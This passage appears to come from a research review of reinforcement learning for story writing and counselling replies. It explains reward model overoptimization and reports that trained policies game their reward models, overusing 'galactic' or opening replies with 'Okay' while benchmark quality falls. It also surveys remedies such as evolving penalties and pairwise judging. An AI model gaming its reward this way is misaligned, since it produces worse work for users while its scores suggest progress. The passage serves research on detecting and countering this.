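*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early paper to measure this effect. It found that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality gets worse, according to the summary in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

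Motwani and colleagues also give a formula that helps explain when training stops working. Imagine that the policy writes two stories and a judge picks one. Compared with taking a story at random, the average gain in quality is:

gain = average difference in quality between two stories × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in quality. If two versions of the dog story typically differ by two points on a ten-point scale, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gain is 2 × (0.75 − 0.5), or half a point. The researchers prove that a small, idealised training step improves the policy's writing if this gain is positive.

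The gain falls to zero if the policy's stories all become equally good or bad, or if the judge picks the better story no more often than chance. If the judge picks the better story only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.2, and further training makes the writing worse. The gain depends on the judge's accuracy on the policy's current stories, which can fall from 75% to 40% as the stories change, even if the judge stays the same.

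### Every story became galactic

Baldo and colleagues trained a policy with LitBench's prompts and scalar reward model. They measured quality separately with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark in which the policy writes 96 stories. A language model, GLM 5.2, marks each story on 22 criteria, and the benchmark combines the marks into a score out of 100.

The reward model's score kept rising over the 200 training steps, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

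The researchers don't explain why the policy settled on that word. Stories about alien empires may have been popular on r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that supplied LitBench's votes. The policy also named the forum more often in its private reasoning before each story, with the share of reasoning texts that mentioned it rising from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scores only the story. The policy may have been increasingly writing for that forum's readers, or the mentions may have been a verbal habit that spread along with the others.

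### Penalties written during training

The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties for flaws as they appear during training. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, with labels showing which scored above average for their prompt. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring stories, since the reward model already discourages writing like the others. Each flaw must appear in stories for at least two prompts, and GLM 5.2 must describe it clearly enough for another model to check for it in a single story. Each round adds at most one penalty.

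A smaller language model then checks every new story against the list, and the reward becomes:

new reward = r − 0.5 × number of penalties the story triggers

A penalty comes off the list once the policy's stories stop triggering it.

Suppose the policy writes two endings for the dog story. In the first, a neighbour tells the man the dog's name, and the reward model scores it 2.0. In the second, a hostile vet bursts into tears at the man's speech about brotherhood, and a long epilogue explains what the dog has taught everyone. The reward model scores this ending 2.8, but it triggers two penalties, one for opponents who change their minds immediately and one for sentimental epilogues. These lower its reward to 1.8, below the first ending's 2.0.

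GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties in the fiction experiment. One was for raising the stakes to a cosmic scale, as in a story where a sheep turns out to prevent the destruction of a continent. Another was for heroes whose guilty secret turns out to have saved many lives. Others were for stories over 2,000 or 2,500 words, which is longer than anything in LitBench.

| Training | Highest benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
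|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policy trained with penalties scored lower with the reward model but finished 5.7 points higher on the benchmark than the policy trained without them. That gap overstates the benefit of the penalties, because a developer could also stop ordinary training when its benchmark score peaks. Compared with that peak, the policy trained with penalties scored 3.2 points higher at its best and 1.6 points higher at the end of training. But stopping at the peak requires an outside measure that the developer trusts.

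The outside measure here is questionable, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the stories. A policy trained to avoid those penalties could be expected to get better marks from the same model. No person or second model marked the stories. The spread of "galactic" is firmer evidence of a problem, because anyone can check it by counting the word.

Some of the penalties are also matters of taste. They discourage long philosophical speeches, invented worlds that stand for a single emotion, and official documents inserted into the narrative. A judge applying the penalty for inserted documents might well mark down *Dracula*, which consists of diaries, letters and newspaper cuttings. Dynalize therefore reintroduces some of the weakness that Baldo and colleagues see in rubrics, although its rules respond to what the policy is writing.

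### Counselling replies that begin with "Okay"

The researchers, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, repeated the experiment with counselling. They trained a reward model on about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences, and trained a policy to write the next reply in real conversations. They tested the policy on an outside benchmark, MindEval, in which one language model plays 50 different patients and another scores the conversations from 1 to 6.

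The result was much the same. Without penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward model's score kept rising. With penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. GLM 5.2 again wrote the penalties and scored the conversations. Two other language models scored the same conversations, and both also rated the policy trained with penalties higher.

Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A psychologist comparing two replies has little reason to object to the word. It becomes irritating only when most replies start that way, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that. Over 90% of the replies also had at least one of the 20 habits GLM 5.2 had listed, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

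In one conversation, a user was asked what had made them smile that day and replied that they had met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy trained without penalties treated this as the day the couple first met. It complimented the user on how they had "framed it", asked what she was like "on that first date", and offered two other topics. The policy trained with penalties asked whether they had gone somewhere special or done it on the spur of the moment.

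#### Showing the reward model the earlier replies

A reward model given the whole conversation might penalise the fourth "Okay" in a row, so Baldo and colleagues had the policy give up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the conversation so far as context, and the policy's reward was the average of these scores.

This didn't prevent reward hacking. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and GLM 5.2 found some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. The psychologists had probably rarely judged a counsellor who opened every reply the same way, so the reward model had little chance to learn that they would dislike it. The reward model also still couldn't compare one conversation with another.

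#### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to train the reward model against the bad habits. The researchers made about 15,000 new pairs from replies the policy had written during training. The preferred reply in each pair had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on the original data and these pairs.

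A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it too. GLM 5.2 listed 15 habits in this policy, most of which the researchers describe as different from the first set. One was ending a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." The first list was mostly about long-winded replies, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short ones too strongly. This resembles the bias substitution described in the previous section.

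However, the two lists overlap more than that description suggests. At least six of the 15 habits closely match earlier ones, including repeating what the user has just said and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name. So retraining did not remove some of the habits it was meant to correct.

The original reward model was right on 78.5% of its test pairs and the new one on 78.6%, but neither figure predicted what the policy would do.

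### Having a model compare its own stories

Motwani and colleagues assumed that a language model can recognise a good story more easily than it can write one. They therefore used a frozen copy of the starting policy, Qwen3-4B, instead of a reward model trained on human votes, to judge the stories the policy wrote during training.

For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on one criterion, such as whether the characters have believable goals, and each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.

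Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones split the other half equally.

Suppose plot and character have joined the first criterion, and one version of the dog story beats five of its seven rivals on following the prompt, three on plot and six on character. Its reward is:

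1/4 × 5/7 + 1/4 × 3/7 + 1/2 × 6/7 = 0.71

The researchers first trained policies on one criterion at a time. Each policy's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The researchers therefore chose to add a new criterion after 100 steps, when further training on the old one alone starts to lower overall quality.

#### How this differs from a fixed rubric

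With a fixed rubric, the judge reads one story at a time and gives it a single score for all the criteria together. In the experiment, this score rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's success against the starting model did not consistently improve. Once nearly every story scores close to 1, the scores barely distinguish one story from another.

When the reward comes from comparing a model's stories with each other, some stories must always lose, so the average reward stays at one half throughout training. A developer therefore can't mistake a rising average for better writing, but also can't use the average to track progress.

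Judging one criterion at a time also gives a clearer signal. When a story wins an overall comparison, the policy gets the same signal whether the story won for its plot or its dialogue. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when two stories are close in quality and K criteria count equally, an overall comparison carries 1/K² as much information about each criterion as a separate comparison would. With 13 criteria, the fraction is 1/169.

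The researchers tested the two ideas separately on FictionBench, a set of story prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the starting model:

| How the judge rewards stories | All criteria at once | Criteria added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparison between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories rather than from adding the criteria in stages. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much. Three random orders, at 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, did as well as or better than the planned progression from basic skills to style.

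The results were weaker with other judges. On a different benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the full method's stories over those of the starting model 59.2% of the time, but scored them slightly lower when it rated each story separately (40.0 versus 40.8).

The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding one lowered the policy's win rate on FictionBench from 73.9% to 50.5%, because keeping the policy close to the starting model also kept it from improving.

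#### What the human raters found

Three raters, all professionals with some involvement in creative writing, each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained policy's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The preference was weakest for coherence, at 61.5%. The researchers found no sign that raters simply favoured longer stories.

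All three raters agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their kappa was 0.55. This kappa is higher than the experts' for prompted AI text in the "Readers Prefer" study, but these raters aren't necessarily more reliable, since a small model's stories before and after training may differ more obviously than two polished passages.

The raters compared the trained policy only with its starting point, so their votes show that the training improved the stories, but not that the full method worked better than a fixed rubric. The evidence that it did comes from language models, including GPT-5.2, which preferred the full method's stories to the fixed-rubric policy's 71.4% of the time.

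The starting model was also easy to beat. Even after training, the policy won only 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and 27.9% with the 14-billion-parameter one, with GPT-5.2 again as the judge.

### Other rewards for writing, and who checked them

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a pairwise reward model on human preferences. To reduce the number of comparisons needed to compute rewards, it uses one story from each group as a reference, a method later researchers adopted. The other stories get +1 if they beat the reference and −1 if they lose. Eight stories then need seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But the result depends on which story becomes the reference. If it is the best of the eight, the other seven all get −1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them is better.

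*Rewarding Creativity* uses this method with its generative reward model. Human evaluators compared stories written for the same 300 prompts. They preferred the trained policy's stories to its starting model's 72.4% of the time, to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time, and to those of a policy trained with a scalar reward model 66.8% of the time. But the scalar reward model had predicted experts' choices little better than chance, so the policy trained on it had received very little useful guidance.

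It is less clear whose preferences the generative reward model learned. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs judged by screenwriters and extra pairs on which several language models agreed. But an appendix attributes the preference data to language models and mentions human judgements only in passing.

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model on LitBench's story pairs and on short Chinese greetings. A separate model writes criteria for each prompt, such as warmth and brevity for a wedding message, and the reward model then compares two texts by those criteria. The preferred text gets 2 points and the other gets −2.

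The reward also includes a 5-point penalty for failing to plan a long text or for planning a short one. This penalty can outweigh the judgement of quality. A long story that wins its comparison without a plan scores −3, while one that loses with a plan scores −2. The reward therefore trained the policy to tell when a task needs a plan, though Wei and colleagues describe this ability as emergent.

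A language model scored their largest policy on WritingBench, which covers finance and law as well as fiction. The policy's score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 overall and from 73.7 to 80.8 in the literature and art category.

| Training reward | Who judged the policy's writing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench's reward model alone | A language model | Score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 |
| LitBench's reward model with evolving penalties | The language model that wrote the penalties | Highest score 62.1, final score 60.5 |
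| Fixed rubric | Language models | Beat the starting model 57.5% of the time |
| Comparisons, with criteria added in stages | Three human raters | Beat the starting model 70.5% of the time |
| Generative reward model from *Rewarding Creativity* | Human evaluators | Beat the starting model 72.4% of the time |
| Generative reward model with criteria for each prompt | A language model | Score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 |

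The results in the last column can't be compared with each other because the starting models, prompts and judges all differ. For two of these rewards, people confirmed an improvement over the starting model. Neither group compared early and late stages of training, so the evidence that stories get worse with prolonged training comes from language models and counts of repeated words.

### Losing variety

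Most of these training methods compare a story only with others written for the same prompt. If all 16 stories for every prompt contain the word "galactic", the word gives none of them an advantage or disadvantage, so the reward doesn't push the policy to stop using it. Someone who reads only one of the stories may not mind the word, but a regular user will soon notice the repetition.

Researchers often measure variety by *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. In the experiments by Motwani and colleagues, the policy trained with a fixed rubric ended with 73% of its original entropy, while the one trained with comparisons and staged criteria kept 93%. With comparisons but no stages, entropy had already fallen to 83% after 300 steps. So the stages may help preserve variety more than they improve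 quality.

A count of repeated phrases supports the same conclusion. The starting model had a repetition score of 11.5, compared with 13.6 after training with the fixed rubric and 7.5 after training with the full method.

Wei and colleagues found that entropy fell throughout training in all three of their policies, which they interpret as the policies becoming more decisive. That may be partly right, because a policy that stops choosing bad words will also have lower entropy. High entropy also doesn't guarantee varied stories, since a policy could tell the same story repeatedly in different words. Neither Motwani and colleagues nor Baldo and colleagues had people read many stories by one policy and judge how similar they were.

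A developer can also reward variety directly. Motwani and colleagues gave a bonus to stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of other stories for the same prompt. The policy's win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, though it did slightly better on a benchmark that asks for ten required elements in each story. The lower win rate doesn't prove the stories were worse, because LLM judges may favour predictable prose. The bonus also wouldn't stop a policy from reusing the same set of eight different plots for every prompt.

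Comparing stories across prompts would address this more directly. A developer can find an overused word like "galactic" by counting words in a few hundred stories, but repeated plots are harder to count, and finding them would probably require people to read the stories.
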